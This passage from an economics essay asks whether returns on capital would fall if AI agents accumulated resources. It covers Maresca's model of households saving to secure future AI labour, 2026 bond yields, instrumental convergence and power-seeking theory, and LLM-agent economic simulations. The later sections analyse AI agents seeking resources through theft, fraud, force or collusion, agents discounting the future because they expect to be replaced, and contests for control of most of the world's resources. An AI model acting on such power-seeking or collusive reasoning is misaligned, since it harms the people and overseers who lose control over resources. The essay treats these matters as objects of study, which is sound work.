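where k is the household's capital at the moment of arrival and K is the average. If λ = 0, everybody gets the same and wealth makes no difference. If λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour, and with a higher λ the richest get almost everything. Maresca leaves open whether markets or politics would produce this division.

Capital thus has two benefits before AI arrives, its ordinary return and a chance of a larger share of AI labour. Bonds have only the first kind of benefit. Nobody would hold a bond unless its interest rate made up for the lost chance, so

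bond rate = return on capital + strategic premium.

A rough calculation shows why the premium can be large. With Maresca's parameter values, 1% more AI labour forever is worth about a year's consumption, if each unit of consumption counts at its current marginal value. With a 2% chance that AI arrives next year, the prospect of that extra labour is worth 2% of a year's consumption. To get it, a household must own 1% more capital, which in the model's normal state costs about 10% of a year's consumption. The premium would therefore be about 20 percentage points if people kept consuming as usual. Instead, they consume less and save more, which makes each unit of consumption more valuable and shrinks the premium.

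Since all households are identical, they all save the same extra amount and none gets ahead of the others. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off if they could all agree to save less.

Utility is logarithmic, β is 0.99, α is 0.36 and depreciation is 2.5% a year. Productivity grows by 1.8% a year before AI and 30% a year afterwards. Maresca takes the probabilities of arrival from forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which puts more weight on the near future. The model gives these interest rates in its first year:

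| | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| λ = 1 | 9.9% | 16.3% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| λ = 2 | 10.5% | 17.7% | 12.9% | 14.1% |
| λ = 4 | 10.9% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 15.4% |

Long-term rates are well above 3% even with λ = 0, because people who expect to be much richer later want to consume more now. Competition for AI labour adds between 5 and 10 points to the 30-year rate, and up to 15 to the one-year rate. Most of the effect appears as soon as wealth matters at all, and raising λ from 1 to 4 adds little. After AI arrives the premium disappears, but fast growth takes the interest rate to about 35% by Maresca's account. (The paper's own formula gives 31% for these values.)

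While households wait for AI, they build up so much capital that its return falls, as in Aiyagari's economy. Bond rates still stay high. Households keep saving despite the lower return on capital because they also want to be richer than their neighbours.

With λ = 1, households initially save about 80% of output. Without the competition, their saving would be negative for the first 5 to 12 years. Maresca calls the savings rates "admittedly extreme" and expects real households to react less.

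A more important assumption here is that nobody in the model can build AI labour, so a household can get more of it only by being rich when it arrives. Maresca fixed the total to isolate the effect of redistribution, and mentions AI labour accumulated through investment as an extension. If people could buy machine workers at a constant price, as in the example above, a household that started late could still buy some. Being rich at the moment of arrival would then bring no advantage beyond the wealth itself and the high returns it earned. The premium would vanish, although the expectation of faster growth would still raise interest rates.

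### What interest rates in 2026 can tell us

Real interest rates, which are net of inflation, rose during 2026 but remain far below Maresca's predictions. The American ten-year real yield was 2.91% on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). In Maresca's model, the rate would be about 2.8% if nobody expected transformative AI. The 30-year real yield was around 3% in August, close to an 18-year high, according to Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). The lowest 30-year rate in the model with competition for AI labour is 12.2%.

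The low yield is evidence against the model as a whole, but it does not show which part is wrong. Investors may not believe the forecasts. Maresca notes that most households probably expect the economy to continue much as before. Or investors may believe the forecasts but not expect wealth to buy a share of AI labour. They may also expect AI to put their own jobs at risk, and so would save more as a precaution and push interest rates down, as in the rest of the Bewley–Huggett–Aiyagari literature. A yield of 3% could result from large effects that partly cancel out.

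The recent rise in long-term yields is also hard to interpret. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, shows that the increase in ten-year yields since February was mostly in real rates, so higher expected inflation is not the main explanation. Robertson lists several other possible causes. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, while the American government was running a deficit of about 6% of GDP. Growth was strong, and central banks had stopped buying bonds. According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the rise to AI, mostly because investors expected faster growth.

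In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), Brooks uses American data on saving and investment to argue that the government deficit explains the rise in yields much better than data center construction does. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), Brooks adds a test from early November, when AI shares fell sharply on fears of tighter regulation. If AI had been driving up long-term yields, they should have fallen too, but the yield on ten-year borrowing that starts ten years from now did not. However, that single week also included an election and a strong jobs report, and a delay in building data centers need not change anyone's view of the economy in the late 2030s.

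A technology that makes capital more productive raises interest rates for a while at any value of σ, so even if AI had caused the whole rise, that would not show that returns have stopped falling with accumulation. In Aiyagari's economy, people respond by accumulating capital until the rate is back below ρ, whereas with σ = 2 the rate settles at 5.0%. The two economies look alike early in a boom, when capital is scarce relative to its new uses, and differ only after decades of accumulation.

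## Whether populations of AI agents would meet the other conditions

If some essential work always needs people, or if land and energy stay scarce, returns will still fall as capital accumulates. How far they fall depends on the savers. Aiyagari's savers are impatient, value extra consumption less as they get richer, face separate risks, take prices as given and never steal. AI agents might differ from them on all these points.

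### The argument that capable agents seek resources

Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, listed resource acquisition among four "natural drives" of self-improving systems, alongside efficiency, self-preservation and creativity. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the underlying idea instrumental convergence: some means are useful for so many different ends that almost any intelligent agent is likely to pursue them. An agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants more digits of pi can both use more matter, energy and computers. Even a modest goal may not limit how much an agent uses. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had really made 32, as long as it had no better use for those resources.

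Alexander Turner and colleagues turned the idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define power, roughly, as how well an agent can expect to do from its current position if its goals are random. For example, if each final state has a random value between 0 and 1, the best of three reachable states is worth 3/4 on average, and the best of two is worth 2/3. So in the environments the theorems cover, most goals favour keeping options open. The paper also gives exceptions, in which gaining power is a detour and the action that leads to more power is no more likely to be best.

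Philosophers have questioned how much follows from this. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that resources would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue them, and that many agents will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity. The second does not follow from the first, because agents have several goals at once. For example, money would help Thorstad with many things, but that does not mean Thorstad would rob a bank. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers an agent with random desires and finds that its choices are biased only in certain ways, such as towards options that leave less to chance.

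Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Power is useful for most goals, but an agent often can't rank its options by power, because one option may give it more power to do some things and less to do others. The argument predicts behavior better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

Most of this literature studies a single agent, under rules that fix what each action yields. Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition is mainly about a "singleton", an agent without serious rivals, and he warns that competition between agents of similar power may change the conclusion. Modeling a competitive economy is one way to work out how. In such an economy, resources remain useful to everyone, but the return on acquiring more depends on how much everyone has already acquired.

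### Impatience

In Aiyagari's economy, people stop saving when they would rather consume. For an AI agent, consuming would mean using resources for what it ultimately wants, such as making paperclips, and saving would mean building more factories first. An agent that values a paperclip made in a thousand years as much as one made today has a discount rate ρ of zero.

Because r cannot settle above ρ, the ceiling on r approaches zero as ρ does. Savers with no impatience (ρ = 0) would hold at least 10.5 units of capital per worker, the level at which r reaches zero in Aiyagari's economy, and more if they feared bad years. The only certain limit on their holdings would then be the physical maximum of 52 units. If they could also store goods without loss, r could not fall below zero, and those who faced lasting risks would add to their stores forever. A few agents with no impatience would be enough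 to lower the ceiling to zero, since the most patient savers set it for everyone.

Bostrom argues that discounting would not stop an agent from expanding into space. The resources that a probe will collect in 100 million years are worth almost nothing today, but so is the cost of sending it at that time. This is correct if every probe brings back the same amount. Discounting still applies to the delay between sending a probe and receiving its resources, which Bostrom treats as a constant factor. In an economy where returns fall, that factor eventually makes another investment not worth its cost.

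An agent may also behave impatiently because it expects to be replaced. If there is a 10% chance each year that its owners will replace it, and it cares only about what it does itself, its effective discount rate is 11% even if it is otherwise perfectly patient. But an agent that wants paperclips, whoever makes them, would not discount the future for this reason if it could leave its factories to a successor with the same goal.

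Researchers have measured patience in large language models in two ways. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for advice on spending, saving and investing. The researchers simulated the lives of people who followed the models' answers, then estimated the β and γ that would lead an ordinary saver to accumulate similar wealth and hold similar shares of it in stocks. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used a standard questionnaire that offers a smaller sum now or a larger one later. It describes the answers by a number k, where a reward D days away is worth its face value divided by 1 + kD.

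| Source of the estimate | Estimate | Implied discount rate over one year |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from GPT-5.2, people's own requests | β = 1.034 | −3.3% |
| Advice from GPT-5.2, structured request | β = 0.990 | 1.0% |
| Advice from Gemini 3 Flash | β = 1.054 | −5.1% |
| Advice from GPT-5.6 Terra | β = 1.032 | −3.1% |
| Questionnaire, Claude and Gemini | k = 0.0016 | 58% |
| Questionnaire, human control group | k = 0.013 | 475% |

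The language models look more patient than people on the questionnaire, but a discount rate of 58% a year is still very impatient for these economies. Someone who discounted at that rate would never save at a 4% return. The models' advice, however, implies that consumption matters more the later it comes. The two kinds of estimate differ by about 60 percentage points, so neither can be used to represent AI's patience in Aiyagari's economy.

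Language models may not have a stable time preference to measure. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices did not vary with the delay and the size of the reward in the way that consistent discounting requires. When two small models in the questionnaire study were told to answer as heroin users, k rose by about 60%. In a conversation reported in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a language model explained an earlier answer by writing that it had no use for money and had estimated how long a typical person would be willing to wait. An agent's patience therefore probably depends on the role and goal its developers and users give it, though nobody has tested this for agents that manage large resources over long periods.

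The advice may affect returns even if AI agents never own anything. Around half of American and British adults use these systems for financial guidance, according to surveys cited by Choukhmane and colleagues. Their simulations draw returns from historical data, so returns do not fall however many people follow the advice. If everyone followed it and left their wealth to heirs who did the same, then with Aiyagari's technology and a ρ of −3.3%, r would have to be below −3.3% and capital above 24 units per worker. This is only a rough indication, because lifetime utility can be infinite when β is above 1 and people live forever. Long before capital reached that level, saving so much would have become a bad choice for anyone who wanted the returns in the simulations.

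### Diminishing value of resources

If an agent values the millionth paperclip as much as the first, its marginal utility is constant and the Euler inequality reduces to 1 ≥ βR. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of how well language models solve textbook economics problems, starts from the same equation and notes that constant marginal utility removes the motive to smooth consumption.

An agent of this kind invests everything when r is above ρ and nothing when r is below ρ. It has no precautionary motive, because losing a unit matters no more to it in a bad year than in a good one. In an economy of only such agents, the return therefore falls to ρ and stays there, as it does under full insurance. The return may fall quickly. An economy that started with 2 units of capital per worker and consumed nothing would pass the full-insurance level of 5.4 units in three years.

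Whether an agent with linear utility accumulates more than cautious people do depends only on its patience, even if its appetite is unlimited. In Mukoyama's version of Aiyagari's economy, people's precautionary saving holds the return at 3.4%. A paperclip maker with the same discount rate as those people, 4.17%, would sell them its factories and spend the proceeds on paperclips. If its discount rate were 1%, it would keep buying and building capital until the return fell to 1%.

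Goals that are easy to satisfy raise a different problem. Once the agent in Bostrom's example has the 32 paperclips it wanted, its marginal utility is close to zero now and later. The Euler inequality then holds at practically any interest rate, so a falling return gives the agent hardly any reason to spend its wealth. This conclusion assumes that the agent has no other use for that wealth.

The advice that Choukhmane and colleagues studied is more like a cautious person's, with an implied relative risk aversion γ of between 4.7 and 5.3. If AI agents managed their own wealth this way, we would expect more precautionary saving and a lower return than with log utility. *Continuous-Time Heterogeneous Agent Models with Recursive Utility and Preference for Late Resolution* finds that higher risk aversion lowers the equilibrium rate even when people's willingness to shift consumption over time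 stays the same. The extra saving comes from people near the borrowing limit. Far enough from the limit, the less risk-averse savers in the paper's comparison save more, apparently because their economy has a higher interest rate.

But the advice on using savings does not match what a cautious saver would do. After a job loss cuts income by about half, GPT-5.2 recommends cutting consumption by about as much, even when the person has enough savings to avoid the cut. The recommended cut is smaller when a structured request states the person's full situation. The estimate of γ also depends heavily on the recommended share of stocks, so it may not describe how the same systems would respond to a loss of income.

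### Risks that copies can share

People may be unable to insure one another because they hide information and break contracts. Copies of an AI agent that share a goal have no reason to do either. If they all want more paperclips, no matter which copy makes them, the others can send supplies to a copy whose factory fails. Bostrom remarks that software agents can copy themselves exactly, and that a population of them might be better divided by final goals than by bodies or memories.

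Wang's formula for the interest rate in an economy of loans is r = ρ − θ²σ²/2. With θ = 3, σ = 0.1 and permanent income shocks, uninsured risk lowers the rate by 4.5 percentage points. If the savers instead form many families of ten copies, and each family divides its income equally, the variance of each copy's income falls to a tenth. The gap between ρ and r also falls to a tenth, or 0.45 points. With families of a hundred, the gap is less than 0.05 points.

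Pooling therefore raises the interest rate. In an economy with capital, it also leads agents to accumulate less, because they no longer need large reserves. It does not change their impatience or their other reasons for acquiring resources, so a perfectly patient family of copies would still invest until the return reached zero.

Copies may also fail together, for example because of a flaw in the software they all run. If half of the variance comes from shocks that hit a whole family at once, the gap in Wang's economy never falls below 2.25 points, however large the family is. A recent experiment suggests how this could happen. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents running on the same language model into a simulated town. The agents kept inviting one another to talk although 97% of the invitations failed, mostly because of a limit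 on the number of conversations. The designers chose that limit, but the agents kept making the same mistake for whole runs.

Copies of a program need not share a goal, either. Two companies may use the same language model to manage their money, and each copy may try to make its own company richer. The copies would then face the same problems of trust as the companies. How much risk AI agents would pool depends at least as much on whom they work for as on how similar they are.

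### Agents large enough to change the return

Price-taking is a reasonable assumption when each saver owns a negligible share of capital. An agent that owned half of all capital would notice that building another machine lowered what its existing machines earned.

In Aiyagari's economy, 1% more capital lowers the rental rate, r + δ, by 0.64%. For an owner with a share s of all capital, another unit therefore earns r + δ but reduces the income from the rest by 0.64s × (r + δ). If there is no risk and each owner takes the plans of the others as given, the owner stops investing when

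(r + δ)(1 − 0.64s) = ρ + δ.

With Aiyagari's values and owners who do no work themselves, the long run looks like this:

| Number of equal owners | Interest rate | Capital per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Very many | 4.2% | 5.4 |
| 20 | 4.6% | 5.2 |
| 10 | 5.0% | 4.9 |
| 4 | 6.5% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 9.9% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 25.8% | 1.1 |

A few large owners would keep capital scarce and returns high. This changes the bound on r from the section on unequal patience. If one very patient agent knew that its own saving lowered the return, it would stop accumulating capital before the return fell to its discount rate. Workers would lose, since the wage is 0.66 with a single owner and 1.18 with very many.

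The result depends on the owner having to hire other people's labour. A singleton that owned everything, including the machines that did all the work, would have nobody to trade with, so it could not gain by restricting the supply of capital. It would receive the whole output and would invest until the net marginal product of capital equalled ρ, as many competing agents would if they faced no uninsured risk.

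Many small agents could also act as one large one. They might agree to restrict investment, and *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), a review of AI agents in economics, describes collusion as a recurring concern in research on language-model agents. Identical copies might not even need an agreement. Bostrom mentions agents that treat their own decisions as evidence of what similar agents will decide. A copy reasoning this way could conclude that if it builds fewer machines, a million other copies will too. It would then consider how all those decisions together affect the return, although its own effect is negligible. This is an inference from a theory of choice, and nobody has observed it in a market for capital.

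### Acquisition outside the market

In these economies, savers get resources by working, lending, borrowing and owning capital. An agent could also use theft, fraud, force or political influence, which falling returns restrain much less. The return on capital falls as people build more machines and the total grows. Taking over existing machines doesn't change the total, so the thousandth stolen machine earns as much as the first. Theft is limited instead by the effort and resources it takes and by the consequences of getting caught.

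Theft can still affect the total by changing how much its victims save. Suppose owners expect to lose 5% of their capital each year, whatever they do. They then need a return 5 percentage points higher to keep saving. With no other risk, r would settle at 9.2% instead of 4.2%, and capital at 3.2 units per worker instead of 5.4. Returns would be high because property was insecure, so they would be a poor sign of opportunity for anyone who could not protect what they built.

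Some resources go permanently to whoever claims them first. Bostrom notes that if other agents have already claimed the accessible parts of space, a latecomer may have nowhere to expand. Savers in Aiyagari's economy have no such reason to hurry, because they can build or buy the same machine later at the same price. Where an early claim can exclude everyone else, an agent may acquire resources at a return well below ρ to avoid being too late. Maresca's households, who saved to secure a share of future AI labour, are an example.

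Contests for relative position can also become more wasteful as competitors multiply. Suppose that n agents compete for a prize worth V, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of total spending. An agent that spends x while the others together spend X expects to gain

V × x/(x + X) − x.

It raises its spending until V × X/(x + X)² = 1. If all the agents are alike, then X = (n − 1)x, and each spends

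x = V(n − 1)/n².

For a prize worth 100, two agents spend 25 each, or 50 in total. Ten agents spend 9 each, or 90 in total. As more agents join, each spends less, but their total spending approaches the value of the prize, which is its upper limit. If the prize is control over most of the world's resources, that limit still allows very large spending.

Tarsney expects the instrumental convergence argument to be most predictive in this kind of case, because an agent with a real chance of overwhelming power has the most to gain from pursuing it. The assumption of falling returns fits many small investors well but fits a struggle for control poorly.

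Whether AI agents would break the rules to get resources depends on their other goals, as Thorstad emphasises. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused on moral grounds, which is evidence that it understood the problem. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do with real resources and a real opportunity.

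### Experiments with AI agents in simulated economies

Regmi and colleagues ran the most detailed of the recent experiments with language-model agents. They simulated a town based on the Lakeside district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 places of business and 100 agents. The agents work shifts, buy food and pay each other, and some own businesses and can set prices and wages. They recorded every payment in 91 runs. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks, four lasted twelve weeks, and one lasted 26.

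In one set of runs, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 Nepalese rupees each and still had 96.7% of the money after 13 simulated days. Regmi and colleagues describe the agents as savers by comparison with human households, which typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall, but the human estimates usually cover three months or more. At the same pace, the agents would have spent about a fifth of the grant in three months, which is at the bottom of the human range. A patient saver in Aiyagari's economy would spend much less than 3% in two weeks.

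It is also unclear whether the agents were saving on purpose, because agents who rarely think of spending money can end up with the same accounts as people who save for fear of a bad year. The treated agents spent 200 rupees more than the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Business owners were similarly passive. When twelve times as many tourists arrived, revenue rose 4.6-fold, but wages did not change measurably and owners repriced only about 0.3% of their menu items.

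The longer runs show that short experiments can mislead. The agents' ranking by wealth was almost the same after two weeks as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96, but the correlation was 0.83 after twelve weeks and 0.75 after 26. In the longest run, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.674 to 0.643 and then levelled off, but one run is not enough to establish that the distribution had settled.

Regmi and colleagues found that the choice of language model mattered more than any other factor they varied except the number of tourists. When they replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b, median wealth fell by 23% and inequality rose, whereas removing the agents' memory had no detectable economic effect. Results from one population of AI agents may therefore not apply to another.

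None of this tests whether returns fall. The agents could hold cash but could not turn their savings into new capital, and Regmi and colleagues report no return on saving. EconAgent, an earlier simulation by Li and colleagues, has an interest rate. *Shachi* (2025), which reran it with GPT-4o-mini, describes 100 agents who choose how much to work and consume over 240 months. But a fixed rule, acting as the central bank, adjusts the interest rate, so the rate does not fall simply because the agents own more. *LLM Economist* also uses up to 100 language-model agents, but it studies how a planner should tax them.

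So none of these three experiments measures how returns change as the agents' total wealth grows. A better design would use an economy in which total capital determines the return. Choukhmane and colleagues cite a working paper by Verstyuk and Douglas (2025) that studies language-model agents in one such economy, the Krusell–Smith model.

Researchers have done more with reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (2025) uses it to solve the Huggett and Krusell–Smith economies. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) uses a Bewley–Aiyagari economy to study taxes. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Kuriksha (2021) let households in an economy like Aiyagari's learn from their own past consumption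 how much to save. A few became very rich, and households on average spent a large part of any windfall, unlike the agents in the simulated town.

*Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga, 2025) comes closest to testing whether separate learners arrive at the competitive outcome. Its households choose what share of their wealth to consume, and the return falls as total capital rises. A single household learned the textbook solution for an economy with one representative saver. Twenty households approximately reproduced the results of Krusell and Smith's model, in which savers take prices as given. All twenty shared one neural network, but each received its own reward.

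This seems to be only weak evidence that twenty agents are enough for price-taking, because the design makes the test easy. When a household that supplies a twentieth of the capital and about a twentieth of the labour saves more, it gains roughly as much from higher wages as it loses from the lower interest rate, so it has little reason to limit its saving even if it notices its effect on prices. In the table above, where owners do no work, twenty of them keep the return 0.4 points higher than very many would. An experiment that separated owners from workers could show whether learning agents discover that they can keep the return up by saving less.

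Gabriele and colleagues also chose the households' preferences in advance, using log utility and a discount factor (β) of 0.95. Their results show that software designed to be impatient can learn to stop accumulating wealth at about the point where an impatient person would.
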